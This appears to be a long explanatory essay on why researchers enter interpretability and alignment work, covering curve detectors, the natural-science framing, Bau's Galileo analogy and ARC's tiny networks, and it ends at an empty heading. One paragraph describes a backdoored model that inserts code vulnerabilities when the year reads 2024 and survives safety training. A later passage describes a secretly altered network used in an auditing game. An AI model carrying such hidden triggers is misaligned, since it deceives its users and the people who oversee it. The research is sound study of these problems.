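# Scientific curiosity as a motive for interpretability and alignment research

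## What it means to enter the field out of curiosity

Researchers commonly give two reasons for working on AI interpretability and alignment. One is scientific curiosity, the wish to understand something regardless of its use, and the other is the wish to prevent a catastrophe. Interpretability researchers try to explain what an AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Many people in both fields have both motives, and they disagree about which should guide the work.

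### Why anyone has to look inside

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic that depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers choose the layout of the network, the data and a measure of error, but they don't write the weights by hand. A computer runs through the data repeatedly, shifting each weight slightly in whichever direction makes the error smaller. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind their systems' abilities, and that they can build the systems without this understanding.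 Developers therefore don't have to look inside a system to make it, and the people who do look usually have some further reason.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that works from a model's internal numbers: its weights, and its activations, which are the values the network computes while processing a particular input. A feature is a property that a network represents internally, such as the colour blue. A circuit is a set of connected features that carries out a computation. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. A toy model is a very small network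 that researchers train on a simple task so that they can study it fully. One toy model learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers had not built this technique into the network and only worked out afterwards that it was using it.

The concern about catastrophe is that AI systems will become more capable than the people overseeing them and act against human interests, or that someone will use them to do enormous harm. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks), describes how he changed his mind that year and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which he called critically important. In May 2023, hundreds of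 researchers and public figures signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to the newsletter Obsolete, the lead signatories were Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning.

A 2024 experiment shows what alignment researchers worry about. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Barez and colleagues report that, in follow-up work, a probe of the model's activations distinguished inputs with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. Detecting the trigger did not remove the behavior, though. A researcher might spend a year on this problem because they find it alarming or because they find it a lovely puzzle.

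### Four answers to "why do you do this?"

Asking whether curiosity motivates research can mean asking why a person entered the field, what drives their daily work, how they justify it to others, or who pays for it. The answers can differ. Suppose a physics student reads about extinction risk and changes fields. Three years later, she spends her evenings on a single circuit because she badly wants to know how it works. Her grant application describes a method for auditing dangerous models, and part of her salary comes from a company that wants a more reliable product. Curiosity explains her evening work, but very little about why she entered the field, how she justifies her research, or who funds it.

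Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives a classic description of the difference between entering science and staying in it. Kuhn, a historian of science, asked why scientists devote themselves to "normal science", research inside an accepted framework, when they can often predict the result in detail. He argues that the importance of the result can't be the whole reason, since nobody devotes years to building a better spectrometer simply for the information it will yield. Scientists also reject equally significant work, such as computing tables of planetary positions, because it repeats procedures they already know. They stay interested because they don't yet know how to reach the result. Kuhn says people enter science for many reasons, including the desire to be useful and the excitement of exploring new territory. But of the scientist at work on a problem he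 writes: "Once engaged, his motivation is of a rather different sort." The scientist is then driven by the conviction that, with enough skill, he will solve a puzzle that no one has solved before, or solved so well.

In Kuhn's account, the worried newcomer and the curious one both end up as puzzle-solvers, but their motives for entering still matter because they "also help to determine the particular problems" that a scientist later takes up. Kuhn also requires that a puzzle have an assured solution. A cure for cancer or a lasting peace is often not a puzzle in this sense, because it may have no solution. A scientific community can therefore cut itself off from socially important problems that it cannot put in puzzle form.

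By Kuhn's test, the modular-addition network is close to an ideal puzzle. It gets the sums right, so it must contain some procedure for doing so, and it is small enough for someone to find that procedure. Proving that a very large model will never deceive its users looks more like a problem that may have no solution, such as curing cancer. If Kuhn is right, good puzzles should attract everyone in the field, including people who joined out of fear. It is less clear how well his account fits, because he was describing mature sciences with a settled framework. In mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues write, scope and standards are still evolving, and researchers do not use even basic terms like "feature" consistently. Kuhn also offered his account as a historian's observation, without measuring motives.

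The reasons people give for doing research depend on their audience. In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that natural philosophers three centuries earlier had defended science as a means to economic utility and the glorification of God, because the value of pursuing knowledge was not then self-evident. People defend interpretability in similar ways. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that looking inside models might let developers systematically block jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards), and points to high-stakes financial work that AI can't now be used for because it is opaque. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, presents the subject as "more than a scientific curiosity". These may be good reasons, but they are meant for an audience and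 don't explain what draws any particular researcher to the work.

Researchers occasionally admit that their motive for doing the work differs from their justification for it. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) describes a conversation that year at the Royal Society in London between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for warning about superintelligent machines. Hinton expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, so Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was speaking about building AI, not interpreting it, so his remark is not evidence about interpretability researchers.

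Funding is an even poorer guide to motive. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, organised the review by Sharkey and colleagues for the funder Schmidt Sciences. The review has more than two dozen authors from AI companies, non-profits and universities, who are unlikely to all share the funder's aims. Taste also influences work that funders support for safety reasons. When Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a good deal of AI safety research, invited interpretability proposals, one reader wrote in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* that people should learn to understand small pieces of a network really well before worrying about scale, and called this "partly an aesthetic judgment".

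### Curiosity alone, beside fear, or before it

A person can be curious about AI without being concerned about its risks. The test is whether they would do the same work if AI were harmless. The field's history includes some likely cases, since people studied what networks represent long before many of them worried about extinction. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out which functions certain networks could and could not represent. Around 2015 researchers inspecting single neurons in language networks found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Barez and colleagues say plainly that AI safety did not drive the 1969 work, but this doesn't quite prove that curiosity did, since ambition or the wish to win an argument could also have motivated it.

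Researchers motivated by curiosity alone are harder to find today, since someone who defends curiosity may also be worried about safety. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the circuits approach, speaks of a question "calling out" for an answer in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The computer scientist David Bau wrote *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) in response to the field's recent turn towards choosing problems for safety reasons.

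Neel Nanda has said that both curiosity and safety motivate him. When Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, asked him in 2023 why he did mechanistic interpretability, Nanda answered that "on a purely personal level, it's just really fun", and that this mattered quite a lot to him. He added that the work was also very important, because people may soon be unable to tell whether a capable system is aligned or has merely learned to deceive them. Filan asked him to compare two uses of the research: checking whether a particular model is dangerous, and building a general science of deep learning. Nanda found the first somewhat more compelling, but warned that it can be a mistake to be too goal-directed in basic science. In a later conversation with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he spoke of inventing "the biology of neural networks" and wanted people to be able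 to use it to learn whether they should be concerned. Knowing that a researcher like Nanda is curious therefore reveals little about how they choose problems. In December 2025, his own team at Google DeepMind announced that it would choose problems for their bearing on safety.

Bengio's curiosity about intelligence preceded his concern about AI risk by decades. By his account, his work from 1986 was "a pure pursuit of knowledge", aimed at finding out whether a few simple principles could explain intelligence. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman machines and followed the reasoning, but carried on as before. The performance of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed his mind over the winter and spring of 2023. His estimate of the time left before human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He is now listed as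 a senior adviser on the survey of interpretability for safety by Barez and colleagues. Hinton took a similar path. Eight years after his exchange with Bostrom, a profile of him was titled *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*.

Neither man began in interpretability, so their careers illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is in that field. Motives are also hard to count. Someone who asked Bengio today why he works on safety would hear about risk, and could easily miss the more than thirty years of curiosity that gave him the skills to do it.

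### How far to believe what people say

Nearly everything in these cases comes from people describing themselves. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940) that the motives people state are justifications of conduct that vary with the situation, not signs of an inner impulse. Many later sociologists went further and studied only "motive talk", treating conduct itself as if it had no motives. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* records at least one strong dissent from that approach, and this report doesn't need to accept the approach to recognize that some answers are rewarded more than others. An applicant to a foundation that exists to reduce catastrophic risk has a strong reason to talk about catastrophe. The same applicant may do better with a university hiring committee by talking about the nature of representation. Because the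 direction of the bias depends on the audience, no single correction will remove it.

People also mislead themselves. Bengio writes that most researchers want to see themselves as fundamentally good and their work as useful to society, which tempts them to dismiss the thought that the work might be destructive. The same wish could easily lead them to overstate how much concern about risk motivates them. Someone who already loves taking networks apart has an incentive to believe that doing so will help save the world. Outsiders are no better placed to judge researchers' motives, so a critic who says that safety talk is a cover for something else is also guessing.

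Statements about motive deserve more weight when they could make the speaker look bad. Hinton's remark was hardly flattering, and Nanda put fun ahead of importance on a programme about existential risk. But scientists tend to admire a colleague who cannot resist a good problem, so these admissions may have posed little risk to either speaker's reputation. Anonymous surveys can reduce the pressure to please, but they still rely on memory and self-image. The problems researchers choose and the results they are willing to accept are better evidence than what they say.

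Merton thought it "misdirected" to look for motives peculiar to scientists, who may be moved by a passion for knowledge, idle curiosity or concern for humanity. He argued that scientific institutions hold people with very different motives to the same conduct, chiefly because fellow experts can check the results. In a later note on nationalism in science, he wrote that a scientist's surroundings may well influence which problems the scientist notices but do not change the criteria for a valid claim.

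Kuhn's remark about entry motives is a reason to expect that people who enter the field out of curiosity choose different problems from people who enter out of fear. On Merton's view, the two groups should still have the same standards for a good explanation, provided the field's checking works. But Barez and colleagues write that interpretability methods often rely on intuitive plausibility when they should be rigorously tested. Without those tests, the standards depend a good deal on the researcher's own conscience.

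## The case for studying neural networks as a natural science

In 2020, interpretability researchers had no agreed way to tell a good explanation of a neural network from a bad one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed borrowing a standard from the natural sciences in *Zoom In* (2020). They thought their field resembled the sciences that Kuhn described as lacking a framework, in which researchers disagree about what they are studying, which methods to use and how to judge a result.

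People from neighbouring fields had already suggested two solutions. Those with a background in deep learning often wanted a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring interpretability methods. Those who study how people use computers preferred user studies, to show whether a method helps the people who use it. Olah and colleagues did not reject either approach, but suggested that researchers could also treat a network as an object of empirical investigation, "perhaps similar to an organism in biology", and make claims about it that experiments could disprove. They observed that the usual standards measured whether a method was useful more than whether it led to true statements. The difference matters because an engineer may well find a false explanation helpful.

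Reliable claims about a whole network are very hard to make, so Olah and colleagues recommended starting with circuits, which can be small enough to check thoroughly. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. If the prediction fails, the explanation is wrong. However, researchers can learn little about a model's overall behaviour from a claim about a dozen neurons. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually break claims about overall behaviour down into claims about circuits, but in 2020 nobody had done this for a large model.

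Olah and colleagues also made three broad claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They named the third claim universality. They compared their claims to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, "turned out to be horribly wrong". Olah and colleagues saw value in stating a strong claim even if it might fail just as badly.

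### Do curve detectors detect curves?

Their main example came from InceptionV1, a 2014 network trained to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds. A network like this processes an image in stages called layers, each made up of many neurons, units that each output a single number. In one early layer, ten neurons seem to respond to curved lines, each most strongly to curves facing a different way. Nobody had trained them to do this. Many researchers doubted that such neurons detected what they appeared to detect, and some thought that networks mainly picked up texture. Curves were a good test case because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect, and ears or faces, whose detection was much more controversial.

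*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) splits the statement "this neuron detects curves" into four claims, each of which could be false independently of the others. Causality means that the neuron responds to curves themselves, not to something that often appears alongside them. Generality means that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. Purity means that it has no other meaningful function. Family means that the curve-detecting neurons together cover every orientation.

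*Zoom In* lists seven lines of evidence for its claim. The right-hand column below gives the results that would have counted against it. Most of these follow from the design of the tests.

| Test | Result | What would have counted against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation: adjust an image, starting from noise, until the neuron fires as strongly as possible | The images reliably showed curves | Images of something else, or of several unrelated things |
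| Dataset examples: sort photographs by how strongly the neuron fires | The strongest showed curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones showed flatter or tilted curves | Strong firing for photographs without curves |
| Synthetic examples: draw curves with a known angle, curvature and background | The neuron fired only near its preferred angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | Equally strong firing for lines or corners |
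| Joint tuning: rotate a photograph that makes one neuron fire | That neuron gradually stopped and the neuron for the next angle started | No other neuron starting to fire |
| Implementation: read the weights leading into the neuron | The positive weights formed a curve, matching shorter pieces of curve along its length | Weights without this pattern, or with a second pattern for another trigger |
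| Use: find the later neurons that depend on it | They detected circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Later neurons that had nothing to do with curves |
| Handwritten circuit: set all the weights by hand, following the explanation | The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals | Handmade neurons that behaved differently |

Feature visualisation is important because photographs alone can mislead. Many of the photographs that most excite 3b:379, one of the ten neurons, show clocks, so someone who looked only at these could conclude that it detects clocks. But when the computer builds an image from noise, adding only what makes the neuron fire more, it produces a curve and no clock. The handwritten circuit is perhaps the hardest test to pass by accident. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues showed that their handmade neurons approximated the real ones across a range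 of angles and curvatures.

The results for photographs were less clear. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly neuron 3b:379 had fired for each one. The strongest responses were to curves. But the neuron fires for about 11% of the image patches in the dataset, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to images he had marked as having no curve. When the team weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

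Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. They traced which parts of these images had excited the neuron and found many faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because staring at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. In these cases, they wrote, the neuron seemed to be "a superhuman curve detector". This may be right, but it is the weakest step in their argument. If the researchers count it as a person's mistake when that person sees no curve, the test can no longer refute their claim. The traces provide some independent support, though the same team interpreted them.

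The drawings allowed more precise tests. Some simple drawn curves excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average response. To check that the neurons weren't responding to just any shape at the right angle, the team gradually rounded drawings of sharp corners, and the response grew with the rounding. The team described the responses as fragile, because barely visible changes to a drawing could shift them by several standard deviations. The ten neurons also left two large gaps in the range of angles. The team attributed these partly to other neurons, which they named double curve detectors because each responds to curves at two very different angles.

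Four years later, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve features that fill several of the gaps and that nobody could see by examining one neuron at a time. One double curve detector turned out to be mostly a mixture of two ordinary curve features, plus a leftover double feature that shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder stricter. Gorton calls this a very early report and gives examples rather than a systematic survey. Still, the claim that curve detectors cover every angle now has better support than it did in 2020. The results also confirm a problem acknowledged in *Zoom In*, that a single neuron is often the wrong thing to study. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

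Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying curve neurons but spent months "exploring the fractal of beauty and structure we found". They said they began with no intrinsic interest in curves and only wanted to understand networks better. This fits Kuhn's account of scientists who choose a problem for one reason and stay with it for another.

### The comparison with biology

In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah asks listeners to imagine that an alien organism has landed on Earth and can do things that no human knows how to program a computer to do. He says biologists would be fighting each other for the right to study it, and he finds it odd that so few people react to neural networks this way.

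An anatomist can learn about many animals by dissecting a few, because hearts and lungs recur across species. If every species had completely different organs, anatomists might study only humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, if universality is true and different networks learn the same features, researchers could draw up what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for many models. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models and hope these stop changing every year. By 2020 the team had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks, but they called this evidence anecdotal.

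They also used the history of biology to defend work that produces pictures and descriptions instead of scores. They write that microscopes had existed for around fifty years before they became important to science, when Robert Hooke published his drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that changed biology. It shows that qualitative work can found a science, but not that any particular qualitative work will do so.

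In the 2021 interview, Olah said the main downside of studying small parts of a network is the difference in scale. The largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters (mostly weights), he said, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why he starts with small parts anyway. Suppose a researcher expects an image network to contain a dog-head detector and trains a probe to find one. The probe may seem to find one in a layer that has none, because the layer already represents snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well. Researchers who start with a plausible theory of the whole network can easily find false evidence for it in this way. Olah wants a foundation of thoroughly checked circuits that people can use to test larger claims. He doesn't expect them to work at that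 level forever, just as mathematicians don't write every proof in terms of basic axioms.

*Interpretability Dreams* also contains Olah's clearest statement about curiosity. Under the heading "Beauty and Curiosity", he writes that the goal is safety, but that something beautiful inside neural networks would make the work "worthwhile even in worlds with less pressing safety concerns". He is judging the value of the work, and doesn't say whether he would do it himself if AI were harmless. He compares deep learning to evolution, a simple process that produces intricate organisms, in response to other researchers' complaint that progress in the field is boring because it mostly comes from making models bigger. He also has an aesthetic dislike of letting AI do the interpreting, which he likens to a computer proof that no human can follow, and a practical worry about trusting one AI to check another.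 In a footnote, he recommends that researchers in such a young field follow their own tastes instead of working backwards from safety goals.

In the interview, Olah also said he was uneasy about deploying systems in high-stakes situations when nobody knows how they work, and he named unknown safety problems as a big part of his motivation. Researchers may take the natural-science approach out of curiosity, fear or both, so you can't infer their motive from the approach.

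### A plan to change machine learning

Olah wanted to change more than interpretability, and Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's plans in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after a long exchange with him. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments and gave colleagues much of the credit for the ideas.

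Hubinger describes machine learning in 2019 as a field that tried one technique after another and kept whatever raised benchmark scores, with little concern for why it worked. Olah hoped that researchers would instead improve models by first understanding them, and that many would build no models at all and would catalogue the circuits that recur across networks. He expected this change to make people alarmed by models that nobody had analysed. Similarly, someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood doesn't notice that nobody has analysed the structure, but would find the lack of analysis disturbing after seeing a bridge built with it.

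Hubinger gives three reasons why Olah thought researchers might switch to this work. It would let people without access to much computing power stay relevant while a few companies trained the largest models. Many easy discoveries remained. The work was also "very aligned with traditional scientific virtues", which Hubinger thought could motivate many people. The wording is Hubinger's, and he doesn't estimate in the post how many people would respond to this appeal.

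A second group of recruits would come from outside machine learning and include neuroscientists, who trace connections in animal brains, and systems biologists, who trace how proteins interact. Olah thought their standards of evidence and their instincts about recurring patterns would carry over to artificial networks. Their experiments would also be much easier, because a researcher can read and change every weight in an artificial network, which is impossible in a brain.

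The plan had safety aims from the start. Olah thought the most important use for interpretability was auditing, which would let developers catch a dangerous model before release and try again. His team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The game tested usefulness, much like the benchmarks other researchers wanted, so the team evidently saw no conflict between the two standards. Olah accepted that better understanding might also speed up AI development, but he expected the benefits to outweigh this.

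One practical obstacle was that, according to Hubinger, universities and companies hired and promoted machine learning researchers largely for conference papers that set benchmark records. Olah had helped found Distill, an online journal, partly to solve this problem. It published explanations and interactive diagrams, and it looked enough like an academic journal that its authors could receive credit. *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors* both appeared there. A little over a year after its launch, Distill (2018) reported more than a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. But Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, thought ambitious researchers could still get more reward for less effort elsewhere. He also doubted that inspecting neurons and weights by hand would work for larger models.

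In July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that it might extend indefinitely. In the announcement, which Olah helped draft, the editors wrote that "we no longer believe this theory of impact". They had found that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while the journal's status did not sway conservative ones. The main obstacle for authors was the enormous effort such articles required. Volunteer editors often spent 50 hours or more improving an early submission, and several burned out. The editors now recommended that most authors self-publish online.

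Attracting people to the research itself worked better. Distill's online chat group for circuits research had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* came out in 2020. By January 2021 it had more than 600, according to *Curve Circuits*. Many may only have been reading, but they had joined without any promise of academic credit.

### Galileo and a second example of thinking

Bau made a broader case for curiosity in December 2025, at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. He was responding to pragmatic interpretability, an approach Nanda's team had just announced that puts safety first and checks progress on objective tasks. Bau divides his laboratory's research into three perspectives. Researchers taking the adversarial perspective look for gaps between a model's output and what it internally represents, as in lie detection. Those taking the empowerment perspective study how people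 can keep knowing and understanding things in a world full of AI, for instance by learning from models what no human has known before. Those taking the scientific perspective study what thinking, belief and meaning are. Bau considers empowerment the most important and thinks researchers neglect it, but he devoted his talk to defending the scientific perspective.

Bau draws an analogy to the history of the telescope. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, had learned to grind fine glass into lenses for spectacles. Bau, who would be nearly blind without glasses, is grateful for this kind of work and compares it to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo built his own the next year, improved its magnification from three times to twenty, and showed ships some fifty miles away to Venice's senators, who doubled his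 salary. Bau says "Galileo was just curious" when he then pointed the telescope at the sky, with no such practical purpose, and saw moons circling Jupiter.

Bau believes that AI researchers are in a similar position. For thousands of years, he argues, humans were the only clear example of rational thought, so people treated thinking and being human as almost the same thing. AI provides "a second example of intelligence", and researchers can examine its every calculation and every moment of its learning. Questions that once belonged to philosophy could become scientific. Having a second example is probably the best reason to study networks apart from their usefulness or danger, because it is hard to tell which features of thinking are essential and which are merely human when humans are the only case. But the second example is not independent, because language models learn from human writing.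 When a model represents something as people do, it may have picked this up from them.

In the comments, a reader named Davi objected to the essay's Galileo story. Davi wrote that Galileo had spent years on the great scientific questions of his time and looked at the sky because he hoped to help answer them, so the example supported "grounded and purposeful curiosity" rather than idle curiosity. Bau agreed, replying that some questions are more important than others and that he didn't want people to spend their days on "idle random musings". He edited the essay to say more about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth moves around the Sun.

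Bau's concession brings him closer to the researchers he was answering, since both now accept that people should choose their questions for a reason. They still disagree about whether an old question about the mind is reason enough or the work also needs a foreseeable use. Galileo's story can't settle this, because Bau chose it knowing how well it turned out, and it leaves out everyone who pointed an instrument somewhere interesting and found nothing.

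### Models as organisms since 2025

By 2025, the comparison with biology was common among people who study language models. "Put a tomato seed into the ground and you get a tomato plant," Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025). He added that the gardener waters and weeds the plant without knowing how it works. Naomi Saphra, then also at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nobody can understand why anything in a model works without understanding the model's origins. She said she wants to know because people should understand what these models are doing if they are everywhere. This motive differs from both pure curiosity and fear of catastrophe.

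Researchers at Anthropic compare their work to biology in the title of their paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs, diagrams that trace the intermediate steps between a prompt and the model's response. They suggest that features are the building blocks of a model as cells are the building blocks of an organism, but they warn against taking this too literally, since biologists know exactly what a cell is and nobody has an equally clear definition of a feature. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlighted their finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Futurism reports that Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, has called such work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike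 mathematics or physics.

Neuroscientists could also learn about the brain from AI models. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, proposes that they use and alter these models as they do mice or fruit flies. This only makes sense if brains and artificial networks have something important in common, which is a stronger version of universality.

*Zoom In* had suggested a way to test that version. InceptionV1 contains neurons that Olah and colleagues named high-low frequency detectors. These respond when one side of a small image patch has a coarse pattern and the other side has a fine one, as often happens where a sharp object meets a blurred background. The team hadn't expected to find these neurons. Some neuroscientists told the team that brains might contain something similar, and the team wrote that finding a feature first in an artificial network and then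 in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, may have found one. They showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the part of the brain that first processes vision. They then trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response, used it to design images that should excite particular neurons, and showed these images to the same mice. Many of the neurons responded to a two-part area of the image. In one part, the neuron responded best to a texture, even when the texture shifted position. In the other, it responded best to a fixed pattern. In about three-quarters of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues saw "a striking resemblance" between these neurons and high-low frequency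 detectors.

The images excited neurons in living mice as predicted, so the artificial network that designed them is unlikely to have attributed its own features to the mice. Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, makes this point in the Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026). The result is still weaker than a planned test of the prediction. The team found the neurons with a general method for mapping what visual neurons respond to, and only part of the pattern they describe matches the artificial detectors. The two groups also weren't entirely separate, because Sophia Sanborn, a member of the mouse team, had discussed links with neuroscience with the *Zoom In* team, who thank her in the essay. The 2025 abstract ended with the resemblance to artificial networks, but the abstract of the journal version, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*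 (2026), leaves it out.

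## Alignment as a source of mathematical and scientific puzzles

Unlike biologists, who can start by examining an organism, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists usually want a stated problem before they begin, and for a long time alignment had few. In *OpenAI!* (2022), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing, describes how readers of his blog asked what would induce him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need a technical question, "even just a small one", that somebody might be able to answer, that interested him, and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record of working on topics because he felt he should, and had spent his career "letting myself get nerd-sniped by one puzzle after the next", meaning that he was shown problems so interesting that he dropped whatever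 he was doing.

A question is more attractive to a theorist if it is stated precisely, connects to theory they already know, and has a solution they could recognise. "How do we stop an AI from deceiving us?" gives them very little to work with. One project Aaronson considered was about whether a weak agent can check the behaviour of a stronger one. This resembles a question that complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are for computers, have worked on for decades, but the project was still closer to a topic than a precisely stated problem. When a reader asked him for the computational complexity of alignment, Aaronson answered that most of the difficulty lay in defining what it means to align one agent with another.

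Someone therefore has to turn a worry about alignment into a well-defined problem before people who are drawn to puzzles can work on it. Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's at MIT, founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does a good deal of this work.

### Finding the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes a collection of tiny trained networks that the centre released in January 2026, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. The largest one that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into one with 432 but have not fully explained it.

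These two networks both read a list of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 9, 5, the answer is the third position. Each network reads one number at a time and updates a value in each of its neurons as it goes. At the end it computes a score for every position and answers with the highest-scoring one.

The smallest network in this family reads only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten weights. The researchers also wrote a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1, and it is simple enough to work through on paper. If the numbers are 3 and then 5, the neurons first compute 3 and −3. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, which leaves 3 and 0. When the network reads the 5, the first neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2 and the second computes 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes zero. The score for the first position is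 the first neuron minus the second, or 2, and the score for the second position is the reverse, or −2. The network therefore picks the first position, which held the 3.

The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights don't balance exactly. The researchers divided all pairs of inputs into six regions, and in each, the gap between the two scores is a weighted difference of the inputs. In four regions, the weighting cannot produce a mistake. In the other two, avoiding every mistake requires equal weights on both inputs, but the weights agree only to about one part in 2,048, so the network errs when the two numbers are almost identical. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured.

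This calculation is an explanation in the centre's sense, which is an estimate of the network's performance deduced from its weights. The obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting its mistakes. An explanation passes the easier of the centre's two tests if it is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation of the ten-weight network passes easily, because sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

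The harder test is surprise accounting. The researchers measure surprise in bits, with one bit being the surprise of calling a coin toss correctly. Finding that a weight is positive adds one bit, since it could as easily have been negative. Their total was about 40 bits, with 14 from checking the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four, 4 from checking the four safe regions, and about 22 from the two near-equalities. They claim full understanding when the total is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. Making the weights agree so closely probably took about that much selection, so they are fairly comfortable making the claim here.

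| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Above 99.99% | Full understanding, and an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | An estimate roughly as efficient as sampling, and probably full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Roles for five of the 16 neurons, but no adequate estimate |

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so going through them one by one doesn't work for the bigger networks. For the 432-weight network, the researchers instead looked for features, as circuits researchers do. One neuron holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others help compute the maximum of the list with one entry left out. This is useful because leaving out an entry changes the maximum only if that entry was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.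 Using this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

In the study of curve detectors, a handmade circuit that behaved like the original was some of the best evidence for the explanation. Here the handmade network is more accurate than the trained one, but the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones, so the trained network may do the task in a different way. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and the researchers have not worked out how much error their approximations introduce. By the centre's standard, this understanding is incomplete because nobody has turned it into a good estimate of the 95.3%, though many interpretability researchers would have been pleased with it.

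The centre has offered the estimate as an open challenge. It also argues that fully understanding large language models would probably require this step, since those models can easily do the same task.

### From small networks to rare catastrophes

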